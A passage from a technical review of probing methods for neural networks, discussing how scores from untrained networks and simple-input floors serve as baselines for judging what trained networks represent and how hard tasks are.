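When Garg probed for $\tau^2$ itself, R² fell from 0.64 to 0.34, but the share of headroom barely changed, from 0.84 to 0.85. The probe could still recover from the network about the same share of what the data allowed. Weak identification was the main cause of the lost headroom, since most of the loss came from the falling ceiling.

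A steady $U$ shows only that a probe can still find the information about $\tau^2$, which the network might be using poorly. Under the shift, the network's squared error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an estimator that knows $\tau^2$. Some of that increase was unavoidable, because the shifted data contain less information about it.

The ceiling also matters for tiers, since it limits untrained networks as much as trained ones. On the shifted data, no untrained network could have a true R² above about 0.47 for the summed weights, so with a cutoff of 0.6 the task could never be classed as easy. Where the ceiling can be estimated, dividing the untrained score by it before applying the cutoffs would correct for this.

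A floor that differs between datasets can be just as misleading. Garg probed scGPT, a network pretrained on gene-activity measurements from single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. R² was 0.81 on one dataset and 0.57 on another. Sequencing depth, a technical property of the measurement, already gave 0.60 on the first dataset but only 0.13 on the second. Above those floors, scGPT recovered nearly the same share of the headroom on both, 57% and 52%.

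### The Othello reanalysis

Choosing the simple inputs takes judgement, and Garg advises choosing them before seeing any probe scores. If there is no obvious choice, he recommends a nested series of input sets, each containing the one before. His clearest example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from sequences of moves. Earlier researchers had found that probes could read the state of the board from its hidden states and took this as evidence of an internal model of the game.

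In Othello, placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs to your colour, so working out the board requires tracking flips, which none of Garg's floors do. The richest floor records who placed a disc on each square and when, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg scored the probes by accuracy, with a chance level of 0.46, for two ways of labelling a square: by colour (black, white or empty) and relative to the player about to move (mine, theirs or empty).

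| Simple inputs | Floor, colour labels | $U$, nonlinear probe (0.89) | $U$, linear probe (0.74) | Floor, relative labels | $U$, linear probe (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Plus the last few moves | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Plus who placed each disc | 0.80 | 0.45 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

With colour labels, the linear probe looks respectable against simpler floors but does no better than one that includes disc placement. With relative labels, it recovers 92% of the headroom above even the richest floor, which is good evidence that the network tracks flips.

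The −0.30 is too low. A floor and a probe should have similar capacity, but Garg fitted this floor with boosted decision trees, which can combine inputs in ways that a linear probe can't. When he made every model linear, the floor dropped to 0.76 and $U$ rose to −0.07, which is still negative.

The choice of floor sometimes hardly matters. Garg also probed a network for the energy of a molecular orbital and compared the score with four nested floors, the simplest of which used little more than the counts of each element. The share of headroom only changed from 0.71 to 0.69 across the four floors.

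### Floors compared with untrained twins

An input floor depends on a chosen list of inputs, not on the architecture. An untrained twin receives the same input as the trained network, but its random layers can obscure some of the information and make other parts easier for a probe to read. Its score can therefore be above or below the floor. On the tense task, for instance, the untrained convolutional network tested by Conneau and colleagues scored lower than a baseline that simply averaged its input vectors.

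Other untrained networks match or beat simple inputs. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, tested how well sentence vectors reflect the shapes of parse trees. They measured the similarity of two trees by counting shared fragments, then used regression to predict each sentence's similarity to 200 reference trees from the similarities between the vectors. When large shared fragments counted for less, plain word counts gave a correlation of 0.50. Untrained InferSent and BERT gave 0.51 and 0.53, and the trained versions gave 0.71 and 0.70. (The BERT figures are for its best layer.) When large fragments counted in full, word counts fell to 0.40, but the untrained networks still reached 0.48 and 0.52. The random layers apparently exposed some structure that word counts miss, but the scores alone don't show what it was.

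A floor seems better for comparing what different architectures add to the same input, because it measures them all against the same baseline. The untrained twin is better for measuring what training changed. It is also useful when nobody can list the simple inputs that matter, as with raw images or brain recordings. Because it runs through the same software as the trained network, it can pick up accidental cues, such as the padding in Wieting and Kiela's experiments, that a hand-written list of inputs would probably leave out.

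The two references are similar when the floor describes the entire input. Garg revisited published claims that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. His floor used only the spelling of each name, split into overlapping strings of two to four characters. For places around the world, spelling gave an R² of 0.61 and the larger Llama-2 gave 0.91. For places in New York City, spelling gave 0.33, and two sizes of Llama-2 gave 0.22 and 0.36. Spelling includes the whole name, so in principle this floor has as much information as the network's input. Like an untrained twin, it has no knowledge from training.

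Like normalised gain, $U$ is unstable near the ceiling. In another of Garg's reanalyses, word patterns alone predicted the age, gender, education and socioeconomic status of simulated chatbot users with 92% to 98% accuracy, while the published probes scored 94% to 98%. The values of $U$ range from −0.24 to 0.27 and mean very little, so he compares the raw scores instead.

### When equal scores rest on different information

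Subtracting an untrained score assumes that the trained and untrained scores are comparable. Chrupała and Alishahi use the same networks to make a case for subtraction with one method and against it with another. They trained recurrent encoders on arithmetic expressions such as ((6+2)-(3+7)) and compared them with a randomly initialised encoder.

Subtracting the untrained score works for representational similarity analysis (RSA), which has no fitted probe. RSA measures how similar the vectors and the syntax trees are for every pair of expressions, then correlates the two sets of similarities. With large fragments discounted, the random encoder scored −0.33, meaning that expressions with similar trees tended to have less similar vectors. An encoder trained to rewrite expressions in another notation scored 0.53. Chrupała and Alishahi consider the difference, 0.86, a better estimate of training's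 effect than 0.53, because training first had to overcome a negative correlation.

Chrupała and Alishahi also ran the regression method on the same encoders. The random one scored 0.63 and the trained one 0.96, a difference of only 0.33. A regression can turn a negative relationship into a good prediction by flipping the sign of a weight, so information that the random encoder held in quite a different form still raised its score. They call subtracting the random score from the trained one misleading here, and extend the warning to ordinary probes.

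For example, suppose the target is $A + B$, where $A$ and $B$ are independent and have equal variance. If a probe can read only $A$ from the untrained twin and only $B$ from the trained network, its R² is 0.5 on both. The gain is therefore zero, even though training has replaced all the information the probe was using.

*Conditional probing* offers a remedy. It uses the term "baselined probing" for the usual practice of scoring a baseline and a representation separately and subtracting. In conditional probing, one probe receives both the baseline and the representation, and another receives the baseline with zeros in place of the representation. Because both probes have the baseline, the difference between their scores measures only what the representation adds, with no penalty for omitting information the baseline already supplies. In the example above, the conditional gain is 1.0 − 0.5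 = 0.5.

The original baseline was a language model's word embeddings, but an untrained twin could be used instead. If a gain is near zero and the conditional gain is large, the two networks are giving the probe different information. But concatenation also gives the probe more inputs to overfit. In one of Garg's tests, adding the simple inputs to the hidden states lowered R² slightly, from 0.60 to 0.59, which could not happen with unlimited data. Conditional gains also have no ceiling, so they shrink when the data become less informative, as they did in Garg's meta-analysis experiment.

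### Correcting for the probe

Other methods examine how much of a score comes from the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks give each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. For part-of-speech tagging, the labels are drawn at random from the same 45 tags. A probe can do well on a control task only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

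On the first layer of ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model, a linear probe tagged 97.2% of words correctly and an MLP 97.3%. The linear probe's selectivity was 26.0 points and the MLP's only 4.5, since the MLP could memorise 92.8% of the random labels. Hewitt and Liang also probed ELMo's second layer and an untrained recurrent network that used ELMo's trained word embeddings. With the linear probe, they found:

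| | Tagging accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Probes on the second layer score only 0.3 points higher than probes on the untrained network, but their selectivity is 10.8 points higher. Hewitt and Liang infer that probes on the untrained network rely on the identity of each word, while probes on the second layer have to use something closer to grammar. This is another case where similar scores have different sources, and the difference shows up in selectivity.

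But nearly all of that 10.8-point difference comes from lower accuracy on the control task. Anything that makes words harder to identify without lowering tagging accuracy will raise selectivity, whether or not the network has learned more grammar. Belinkov also notes that control tasks suit properties of words and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. Untrained scores are easier to obtain for a suite that mixes sentences, images and molecules.

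In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) object to judging a representation by any single probe. They train many probes, plot accuracy against complexity and keep those that no other probe beats on both. One of their measures of complexity is how well a probe can memorise shuffled labels. With very simple probes, the best representation is usually a one-hot code, which only identifies the word. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot codes and fastText vectors, which ignore context, beat BERT at part-of-speech labelling for linear probes of any complexity.

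Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since in English a lookup table built from the training labels already gives 86% accuracy. They then switched to full dependency parsing, where the probe has to find the word that each word attaches to. In English, BERT's area under the accuracy-complexity curve was 0.57, against 0.40 for fastText and 0.39 for random word vectors, although in Marathi fastText stayed slightly ahead of BERT, at 0.27 to 0.25. This is a reason to give hard tasks more attention, which is much of the appeal of tiers. Pimentel and colleagues chose the harder task by reasoning about how much context it needs, whereas using untrained scores would mean choosing it by measurement. Their curves also imply that a tier based on one probe might not hold for a simpler or more complex one.

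Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, let each representation have the probe that suits it best. They score a representation and a type of probe together by the Bayesian evidence,

$$p(y \mid h, P) = \int p(y \mid f)\, p(f \mid h, P)\, df,$$

where $y$ is the full set of labels, $f$ is the probe's outputs and $P$ specifies the type of probe and its prior. This is the probability of the labels before any fitting, averaged over all the probes that the prior allows. A probe that is too simple gives the labels a low probability, and one that is too flexible spreads its probability over many other possible labellings. The representation's score is the highest evidence that any type of probe achieves with it.

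The evidence also rewards fast learning. By the chain rule of probability, its logarithm is a sum over examples,

$$\log p(y \mid h, P) = \sum_n \log p(y_n \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}, h, P),$$

in which each term scores the prediction of one label from the labels before it. A representation that needs thousands of labels loses out on all the early terms. That would suit Zhang and Bowman's tagging results, where the untrained network fell far behind once probe data were scarce.

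Across 28 tasks, Immer and colleagues never found a random representation that beat a pretrained one. But neither of their random baselines was an untrained network. One used a fresh random vector for every example, with no information about the input, and the other used a fixed random vector for each word. They attribute earlier results, including Zhang and Bowman's, to overfitted probes. That explanation is hard to accept for Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTM, which did well on held-out text. Its states depend on the sentence and may well have high evidence on some tasks.

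### What theory can't settle

None of this establishes whether a low untrained score means that a task is hard to learn. In Chrupała and Alishahi's experiment, a probe on the random encoder predicted the depth of an expression's syntax tree with a correlation of 0.80 but its numerical value with a correlation of only 0.01. Sorting by untrained score would therefore class value as a hard task, yet an encoder trained to compute it reached 0.97. The parity of 50 bits would have practically the same untrained score as value, but gradient descent is notoriously bad at learning it.

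The training objective also matters. The encoders trained to predict tree depth or to rewrite expressions scored −0.03 and 0.02 on value, while an encoder with the same recurrent design but a different objective reached 0.97. If two architectures were trained on different objectives, the objectives alone could explain a gap between them on the hard tier. Untrained scores can't show this, because they are measured before any objective is applied.

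A gain over the untrained score also does not show that the network uses the property. Belinkov describes experiments with training data in which every example had the same value of some property, so the network had no reason to learn it. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the trained network's states.

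## Controlled experiments on whether untrained scores track difficulty

Theory doesn't settle whether a property that a probe can't decode from an untrained network is also hard to compute or hard to learn. Testing this requires tasks whose difficulty can be established without a probe. Such tasks are rare in natural data, so the most useful experiments use inputs built by hand, which let researchers know what each task requires.

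### Colour, shape and texture

The idea that untrained networks can predict which features training will favour goes back mainly to Hermann and Lampinen, who used two sets of images. Each Trifeature image shows one object with one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The set has 100 versions of every combination, with random positions and tilts. The Navon images show large letters built from small ones, where the large letter is the shape and the small letter is the texture.

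The untrained AlexNet and ResNet-50 produced the same order (colour, shape, texture), although their scores on the Navon letters differed widely. A linear probe could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of either network. Scores fell across AlexNet's later, fully connected layers, but the order stayed the same.

Hermann and Lampinen then trained networks on images in which two properties always went together. For example, if every triangle is red and every trapezoid is orange, a network can get the label right from shape, colour or both. They probed the trained networks with images in which the properties varied independently. Colour was much easier to read than shape after training on images that paired the two, and shape was easier to read than texture after training on images that paired those. Both architectures gave the same order, which matches the untrained order.

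Training sometimes made the less favoured property harder to decode. In AlexNet, the score for shape fell below its untrained level at two of the layers tested, even though shape predicted the label perfectly. A property can therefore have a negative gain even if it is useful for the training task.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. With only two pairs of properties, preferences chosen by coin toss would match the untrained order in a given architecture a quarter of the time. Hermann and Lampinen also used the same initial weights across experiments, so we can't tell how much the untrained order depends on the random initialization. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, later described the result cautiously, writing that networks "typically" favoured the feature that was easier to read before training.

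### Linear features against XOR

Hermann and Lampinen tested difficulty, which isn't quite the same as preference, more directly. They defined a feature's difficulty as the minimum complexity of a network that can extract it. Their inputs were lists of 32 bits. A single linear layer could extract the easy feature. The hard feature was the XOR of two bits (1 when exactly one of them is 1), which needs at least one hidden layer.

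A linear probe on the last hidden layer of an untrained MLP decoded the easy feature with about 75% accuracy and the XOR feature no better than chance (50%). Networks also learned the easy feature first. Trained networks relied more on the easy feature even when it agreed with the label only 80% of the time and the XOR feature agreed 90% of the time.

Here the untrained score agrees with a definition of difficulty that doesn't involve probes. Some agreement is expected, because both the probe and the definition of "easy" are linear. But it wasn't guaranteed, since a single suitable ReLU unit is enough to make XOR readable by a linear probe, and the random layers contained hundreds of nonlinear units.

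A counting argument suggests why those units didn't help. If the bits are independent and equally often 0 and 1, the XORs of different pairs are uncorrelated with one another. For any set of uncorrelated targets, the R² values of linear probes on the same layer can't add up to more than the number of units in that layer. The last hidden layer had 64 units, and 32 bits form 496 pairs, so

$$\frac{1}{496}\sum_{i<j} R^2_{ij} \le \frac{64}{496} \approx 0.13.$$

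Random weights favour no particular inputs, so the expected R² for any one pair is also at most 0.13. The parity of four bits has 35,960 possible groups, so the limit drops to about 0.002. The limit has no effect for single bits because there are only 32 targets.

This connects untrained scores to difficulty, at least for parities. The more inputs a parity combines, the more parities of the same kind there are, and a random layer can't represent them all. But this limit depends on the layer's width, and at 496 units or more it no longer rules out a high score on every pair, so a wider network could make the same XOR task look easier.

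In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) repeated the experiment with a harder feature, the parity of four bits. They note that computing parity takes a deeper and wider network, more training updates and more examples than reading a single bit. Their MLP had the same layer sizes as the earlier one, but a linear probe on the untrained network now decoded the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy.

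The easy feature's chance-corrected score was about 0.50 in the first study and at least 0.96 in the second. With cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.2, the feature would be classed as medium in the first study and easy in the second, even though it was linear and the network had the same shape in both. The later experiments copied the easy bit into four inputs and used larger datasets, either of which might explain the higher score.

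After training, the two features also differed in how much of the variance in the last hidden layer they accounted for. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the networks learned both features perfectly, but the easy one accounted for over half the variance and the hard one for only around 5%. Teaching the network the hard feature first narrowed the gap, so learning order explains part of it. A penalty on large weights constrains a probe more when a feature has little variance, so a probe trained with this penalty could understate what networks have learned about the hardest tasks.

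### Where the order is less clear

The 2024 paper also retested colour, shape and texture, using new images and networks trained to classify all three at once. Colour was again the easiest to learn. Shape was the slowest, both in plain convolutional networks and in ResNets, whereas texture had ranked last in the 2020 untrained scores.

The new textures and shapes were simpler, and the objects were no longer tilted at random. These changes might also have swapped the order of shape and texture in the untrained scores, or untrained scores might not predict which of the two a network learns faster. The paper compares learning speeds here, not untrained scores, so we can't tell which explanation is right. In either case, the order of two fairly similar tasks seems to depend on details of how the images were drawn.

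The features a network learns most easily aren't always the ones it represents most strongly. At the final pooling layer, colour accounted for the most variance in the plain convolutional networks, but shape accounted for the most in the ResNets, even though the ResNets learned shape last. In images with three objects and two-way labels, colour and texture accounted for more variance than shape in both types of network.

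Hermann and colleagues found another influence on training that an untrained score could miss. They separated a feature's predictivity (how well it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In their synthetic data, each input is

$$x = \alpha_s w_s z_s + \alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $z_s$ and $z_c$ are two features, $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in 100 dimensions, and $\alpha_s$ and $\alpha_c$ set how strongly each feature appears. A linear probe on the input can recover both features exactly, whatever the amplification, so an input floor would rate them as equally easy.

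Nonlinear networks nevertheless relied more on the amplified feature when both were equally predictive. When one was 64 times stronger than the other, networks leaned on it more than an optimal classifier would, even though it matched the label 85% of the time and the weaker feature 90%. Linear networks had little such bias. For wide two-layer ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derive, with some approximations, that the network is more sensitive to the first feature when

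$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 > a_2^2\mu_2^2,$$

where $a$ is a feature's amplification and $\mu$ measures how far apart it places the two classes. A probe score says little about $a$ when the probe can rescale its inputs freely.

### Digits and carries

Arithmetic is a sharper test because the computation behind every target is known. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (Gomezjurado Gonzalez, 2026) trained transformers on one step of the Collatz map, which takes an even number $n$ to $n/2$ and an odd one to $3n+1$. The input is the digits of $n$ in a chosen base, and the output is the digits of the result, $T(n)$.

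In base 8, the remainder of $n$ after division by 2, 4 or 8 depends only on the last digit. The remainder after division by 16 also needs to know whether the second-last digit is odd. The leading digit of $T(n)$ can depend on every digit, because a carry may travel the length of the number. Linear probes on the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input, gave these accuracies:

| | $n$ mod 16 | Carry into the second-last digit | Total carry depth | Leading digit of $T(n)$ |
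|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits, no network | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.607 |
| Random encoder | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.852 |
| After 2,000 training steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| After 160,000 training steps | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

The trained and random encoders differ only on the two targets that combine information across digits. The untrained scores also put the tasks in a sensible order, but with a cutoff of 0.6, the leading digit would join the remainders in the easy tier. A probe on the raw digits could always guess the most common answer, so the leading digit's chance level can't be above about 0.61, and its corrected untrained score is at least 0.62.

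The random encoder also beat the raw digits by 24.5 points on this target. Its layers had mixed the digits in a way that helped the linear probe, so the untrained score partly reflects the same combining that makes the task harder.

Untrained scores change again with a different network. Gomezjurado Gonzalez probed a randomly initialised copy of the language model Pythia-160M at the last input position instead of averaging over positions. The probe still predicted the last digit perfectly, but its accuracy on $n$ mod 16 and $T(n)$ mod 8 was between 0.73 and 0.94.

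Gomezjurado Gonzalez also calculated a good independent measure of difficulty before training. Computing $3n+1$ from right to left involves passing a carry from each digit to the next. In base 6, this carry depends only on the digit. In base 8, a digit such as 5 passes on a 1 if it receives no carry and a 2 if it receives a carry of 1, so changing the last digit can affect digits far to its left.

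The carry measure is the largest difference that the incoming carry can make to the distribution of outgoing carries. It is zero when the base is divisible by 3, and one over the base for the others tested. It predicted well how many different training numbers a network needed to reach 90% accuracy on new ones:

| Base | Carry measure | Training numbers needed (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 417 and 402 |
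| 12 | 0 | 1,764 and 1,638 |
| 24 | 0 | 2,047 and 2,003 |
| 16 | 1/16 | 5,115 and 5,812 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Input length doesn't explain this, since numbers are longer in base 6 than in base 8. When Gomezjurado Gonzalez replaced $3n+1$ with $5n+1$, the easy bases became 10 and 20, as the carry measure predicts, and base 6 needed around 10,000 numbers. The measure doesn't explain everything, because base 12 needs about four times as many numbers as base 6 even though both have a measure of zero.

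This setting would be well suited to testing difficulty tiers by probing random encoders in all six bases and checking whether their scores predict how much training data each base needs. The study reports encoder probes only for base 8, so this test has yet to be done.

Another experiment shows how much the answer could depend on the probe. Gomezjurado Gonzalez froze an encoder and trained a new decoder on it, in effect a very flexible probe for the whole task. With 1,000 training numbers, the decoder reached 96% accuracy on a trained encoder and 27% on a random one. With 50,000 numbers, it passed 99% on the random encoder within 2,750 steps, sooner than on the trained encoder. That comparison is a little unfair, since the trained encoder had seen only shorter numbers and all the runs used the same learning rate. Still, the same task can look hard or easy with a random encoder depending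 on how many labels are available, much as Zhang and Bowman found for part-of-speech tagging.

### Properties of permutations

*Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (Meng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) included an untrained control and many more targets. The researchers trained small transformers to compute properties of permutations, which are reorderings of the numbers from 1 to $n$, and then used linear probes to predict other properties that the network had not learned to compute. The 32 properties include the number of fixed points (numbers still in their original place), the number of descents (places where a number is followed by a smaller one) and the length of the longest cycle.

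The average R² over held-out properties was:

| Properties trained on | R² | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.215 | |
| 1 | 0.207 | −0.008 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.272 | 0.057 |
| 8 | 0.308 | 0.093 |
| 16 | 0.301 | 0.086 |

Training on eight properties gave an R² of 0.308, but random weights alone gave about 70% of that score, so training closed only 12% of the gap between the untrained score and a perfect one. Training on a single property did slightly worse than no training. In a parallel experiment on integers, R² rose from 0.200 to 0.371 as the number of training tasks increased, but the paper gives no untrained probe score, so it's unclear how much of either figure came from training.

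Meng and colleagues rescaled each property separately for permutations of each length. This matters for grading because many of these properties tend to grow with length, so without the rescaling, a probe that had learned only to recognise length could have scored well on all of those properties.

An average of 0.215 would fall at the bottom of the medium tier, but it covers very different tasks. A network can count fixed points by checking each position separately. Counting descents requires comparing neighbours, and finding the longest cycle requires following a chain of positions that may run through the whole permutation. The paper plots the untrained score for each property but doesn't rank the properties by the computation they need. Such a ranking would allow a much finer test of whether untrained scores track difficulty than comparing linear tasks with XOR.

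In the fine-tuning control, the measured benefit of pretraining depended on the learning rates. Networks pretrained on 16 properties and then adapted to new ones with 20 examples per property reached 33.6% accuracy, against 34.3% for networks that started from random weights, but the two groups used different learning rates. When the rates were matched, the pretrained networks led on validation data by 11.7 percentage points at the lower rate and 3.0 at the higher one.

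### Difficulty scores for single examples

All of these experiments treat a task's difficulty as independent of the network attempting it. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) examines how far that holds for individual training images. It compares many published difficulty scores for CIFAR-10 images, such as an image's average loss during training or how often a network classifies it correctly and later gets it wrong.

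For a ResNet-20, the different scores largely agreed, with a single component explaining about 85% of their variation. The ranking of individual images was much less reliable. Kwok and colleagues averaged each score over five training runs and split the images into an easier and a harder half. When they repeated this with another five runs, 5% to 20% of the images changed halves.

Architecture had a consistent effect on the scores in addition to this noise. For most scoring methods, the difficulty scores of eight carefully chosen images were enough to tell without error whether a network was a ResNet-20 or a VGG-16, an older convolutional design. Scores from the eight images least sensitive to architecture predicted it no better than chance. Kwok and colleagues conclude that only a minority of images have difficulty scores that don't depend on the model.

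This is indirect evidence about tiers, since the scores come from training and describe single images. A task score averages over thousands of examples, which should remove much of the noise between runs. Averaging won't remove the effect of architecture if a whole group of examples is harder for one design than for another. Before averaging scores across a reference pool of untrained networks, it is therefore worth checking whether each network's scores put the tasks in a similar order.

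### From built features to natural ones

The evidence supports using untrained scores to rank tasks more than it supports interpreting their absolute values. The binary features and the digit tasks both ranked in the expected order, but the same kind of linear feature scored 75% in one study and 98% in another. Most of these tests also compare tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Shape and texture are the closest pair, and the evidence on them conflicts. Untrained scores may therefore separate a few broad tiers of difficulty but be unreliable for ordering tasks within a tier.

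Even the broad ranking may not carry over to natural data. Experimenters usually make the features they build independent of one another and equally common, but most natural properties are neither. Lampinen and colleagues found that a feature present in 10% of the training examples accounted for less variance than an equally complex one present in half of them, although the network learned both perfectly.

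Natural features also vary in how much of the input they occupy. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. The network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. When they shrank the background or removed its colour, accuracy improved on birds shown against the wrong background. How hard it is to recognise the bird therefore depends partly on the rest of the picture.

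The biggest difference may be that a built task usually has one rule, while a natural task mixes cases of very different difficulty. XOR requires the same computation for every input, but in part-of-speech tagging, giving each word its most common tag gets about 90% of cases right, and only the rest need context. An untrained network can score well enough on the 90% to put the whole task in the easy tier, even if the remaining cases are as hard for it as XOR.

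## Architectures compared against their own untrained twins

Testing the grading procedure on natural data requires a study that probes several architectures on the same tasks, with and without training. *How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* is a good example from nuclear physics. It tests whether a network trained on data from one experiment is useful for another. The paper doesn't sort its tasks into tiers, but its tables contain all the scores needed to do so.

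### Two networks for particle tracks

A time projection chamber is a gas-filled detector. A charged particle crossing the gas frees electrons, which drift to a plate of small sensors. The position, timing and amount of charge on the plate give a three-dimensional picture of the track, so each event becomes a cloud of points with three coordinates and a charge per point.

The paper compares two networks that turn such a cloud into 512 numbers. One is a ResNet with 21.4 million weights, whose layers combine each point with its neighbours in space. The other is a PointNet-style network with 83,840 weights. It runs each point separately through the same small network and keeps the largest value any point produced for each of the 512 outputs.

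The researchers trained each network on a simple two-way task, froze it and fitted linear and nonlinear probes for other tasks. They fitted the same probes to five random initialisations of each untrained network. All the linear probes had the same penalty on large weights. The researchers rescaled every feature to the same variance before fitting, so the penalty shouldn't favour networks with more variable outputs.

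Two of the tasks use beams of magnesium-20 and magnesium-21, and the probe has to tell apart protons of two energies and an alpha particle. In the other two, with beams of oxygen-16 and boron-10, it has to judge how many tracks an event contains. For the magnesium tasks, the networks had first learned to separate protons from alpha particles in the magnesium-20 data. For the track-counting tasks, they had learned to separate oxygen events with up to two tracks from events with more. The linear probes had these accuracies:

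| Task | Commonest class | ResNet, untrained | ResNet, trained | PointNet, untrained | PointNet, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20 | 0.543 | 0.911 | 0.978 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Magnesium-21 | 0.563 | 0.852 | 0.951 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Oxygen-16 | 0.482 | 0.601 | 0.701 | 0.801 | 0.835 |
| Boron-10 | 0.517 | 0.521 | 0.627 | 0.872 | 0.899 |

The untrained PointNet beats the trained ResNet on all four tasks, with less than half a percent as many weights. PointNet also has the higher trained score on every task, but the ResNet gains more from training on every task, between 0.067 and 0.106 compared with at most 0.034 for PointNet. The invented example of architectures A and B had a milder version of this conflict between trained scores and gains.

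Dividing each gain by its headroom still leaves the comparison between architectures dependent on the probe. With a ceiling of 1, the normalised gains on boron are 0.22 for the ResNet and 0.21 for PointNet with the linear probe, but 0.35 and 0.51 with the nonlinear probe. On magnesium-21, PointNet's linear gain is 0.001 while its scores vary between runs by about 0.003, so its normalised gain there is noise.

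The paper concludes that the architecture supplies much of the useful structure. In all 16 comparisons (two networks, four tasks and two training tasks), switching from guessing the most common class to a linear probe on the untrained network improved the score more than training did. This count uses macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and then averages over the classes. On boron, always guessing the most common class gets a macro-F1 of 0.34, but tossing a coin would get about 0.50, and a probe on the untrained ResNet gets 0.51. That probe's accuracy is only 0.003 above that of guessing the most common class, and training adds more than 0.10. Measured by accuracy, the count therefore drops to 14 out of 16, which still supports the broad conclusion. However, correcting the probe's macro-F1 for a chance level of 0.34 would give 0.26 and put boron in the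 medium tier, even though the probe had found almost nothing.

### Which tasks count as easy

Correcting the untrained accuracies for chance and applying cutoffs of 0.6 and 0.2 gives these tiers:

| Task | ResNet as reference | PointNet as reference | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium-20 | 0.81, easy | 1.00, easy | 0.90, easy |
| Magnesium-21 | 0.66, easy | 0.99, easy | 0.83, easy |
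| Oxygen-16 | 0.23, medium | 0.62, easy | 0.42, medium |
| Boron-10 | 0.01, hard | 0.74, easy | 0.37, medium |

Every task is easy with PointNet as the reference model, but boron is about as hard as a task can be with the ResNet. The nonlinear probe gives the same tiers, so the disagreement doesn't come from the probe.

The two references also order the tasks differently. Boron is harder than oxygen for the untrained ResNet but easier for the untrained PointNet. Quantile cuts therefore wouldn't make the tiers match, although they would for Hermann and Lampinen's two image networks. Pooling the references produces a single set of tiers, but it places boron in the medium tier, which is inaccurate for both networks.

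Among the trained networks, PointNet leads by an average of 0.034 on the two easy tasks and 0.203 on the two medium ones, so most of its advantage is in counting tracks.

An untrained PointNet may do so well on the magnesium tasks because of how the events were labelled. The researchers drew boundaries on a plot of each particle's range against its energy. PointNet's pooling step takes the largest value of a random function over all the points, which roughly measures how far the cloud extends in some direction, and 512 such measurements describe the length of the track quite well. They capture charge in a similar way. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but a floor built from track length and total charge would. If that floor scored close to 1, the magnesium tasks would be easy because their labels are close to something the pooling step computes anyway.

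The tasks also differ in the amount of probe data, with 34,579 labelled events for magnesium-20 and 5,975 for magnesium-21, but only 4,461 for boron and 2,458 for oxygen. As with part-of-speech tagging, scarce labels could account for some of the gap between the tiers.

### Thirteen untrained image networks

Two architectures can't show how widely untrained scores usually vary. Sarnthein, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Random Teachers are Good Teachers*, give linear probe scores for 13 untrained designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their main experiment trained a second network, the student, to copy the outputs of a random one, the teacher, without any labels. This table covers a selection of the designs, with VGG and ResNet as the convolutional families and ViT as a transformer that reads an image in patches:

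| Network | Weights (millions) | Untrained accuracy (%) | Corrected for chance | Student accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0 | 39.0 | 0.32 | |
| VGG11 | 9.2 | 36.6 | 0.30 | 52.0 |
| VGG19 | 20.0 | 30.8 | 0.23 | 43.9 |
| ResNet18 | 11.2 | 35.5 | 0.28 | 46.0 |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 28.2 | 0.20 | 41.0 |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 19.7 | 0.11 | 27.5 |
| ResNet56 (small version) | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.05 | 27.9 |
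| ViT-Tiny | 0.6 | 32.9 | 0.25 | 35.8 |
| ViT-Base | 7.7 | 41.7 | 0.35 | 44.4 |

Only ViT-Base and ViT-Medium (41.1%) do better than raw pixels. The other designs lose more information than they make readable, at least for a linear probe.

Variation within a family is as striking as variation between families. With the same cutoffs, CIFAR-10 is medium for ResNet18, barely medium for ResNet34 and hard for ResNet50. The untrained score falls with depth in both convolutional families but rises with size in the transformers. A paper that reports a ResNet's untrained score therefore has to give the exact version, and one ResNet in a reference pool doesn't represent them all.

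The results depend on the probe too. Sarnthein and colleagues also classified each image by a vote among its 20 nearest neighbours in the network's output. With this probe, raw pixels scored 33.6%, the untrained ResNet18 37.7% and the untrained VGG11 44.9%. Both networks now scored higher than raw pixels, and the gap between them grew from one point to seven.

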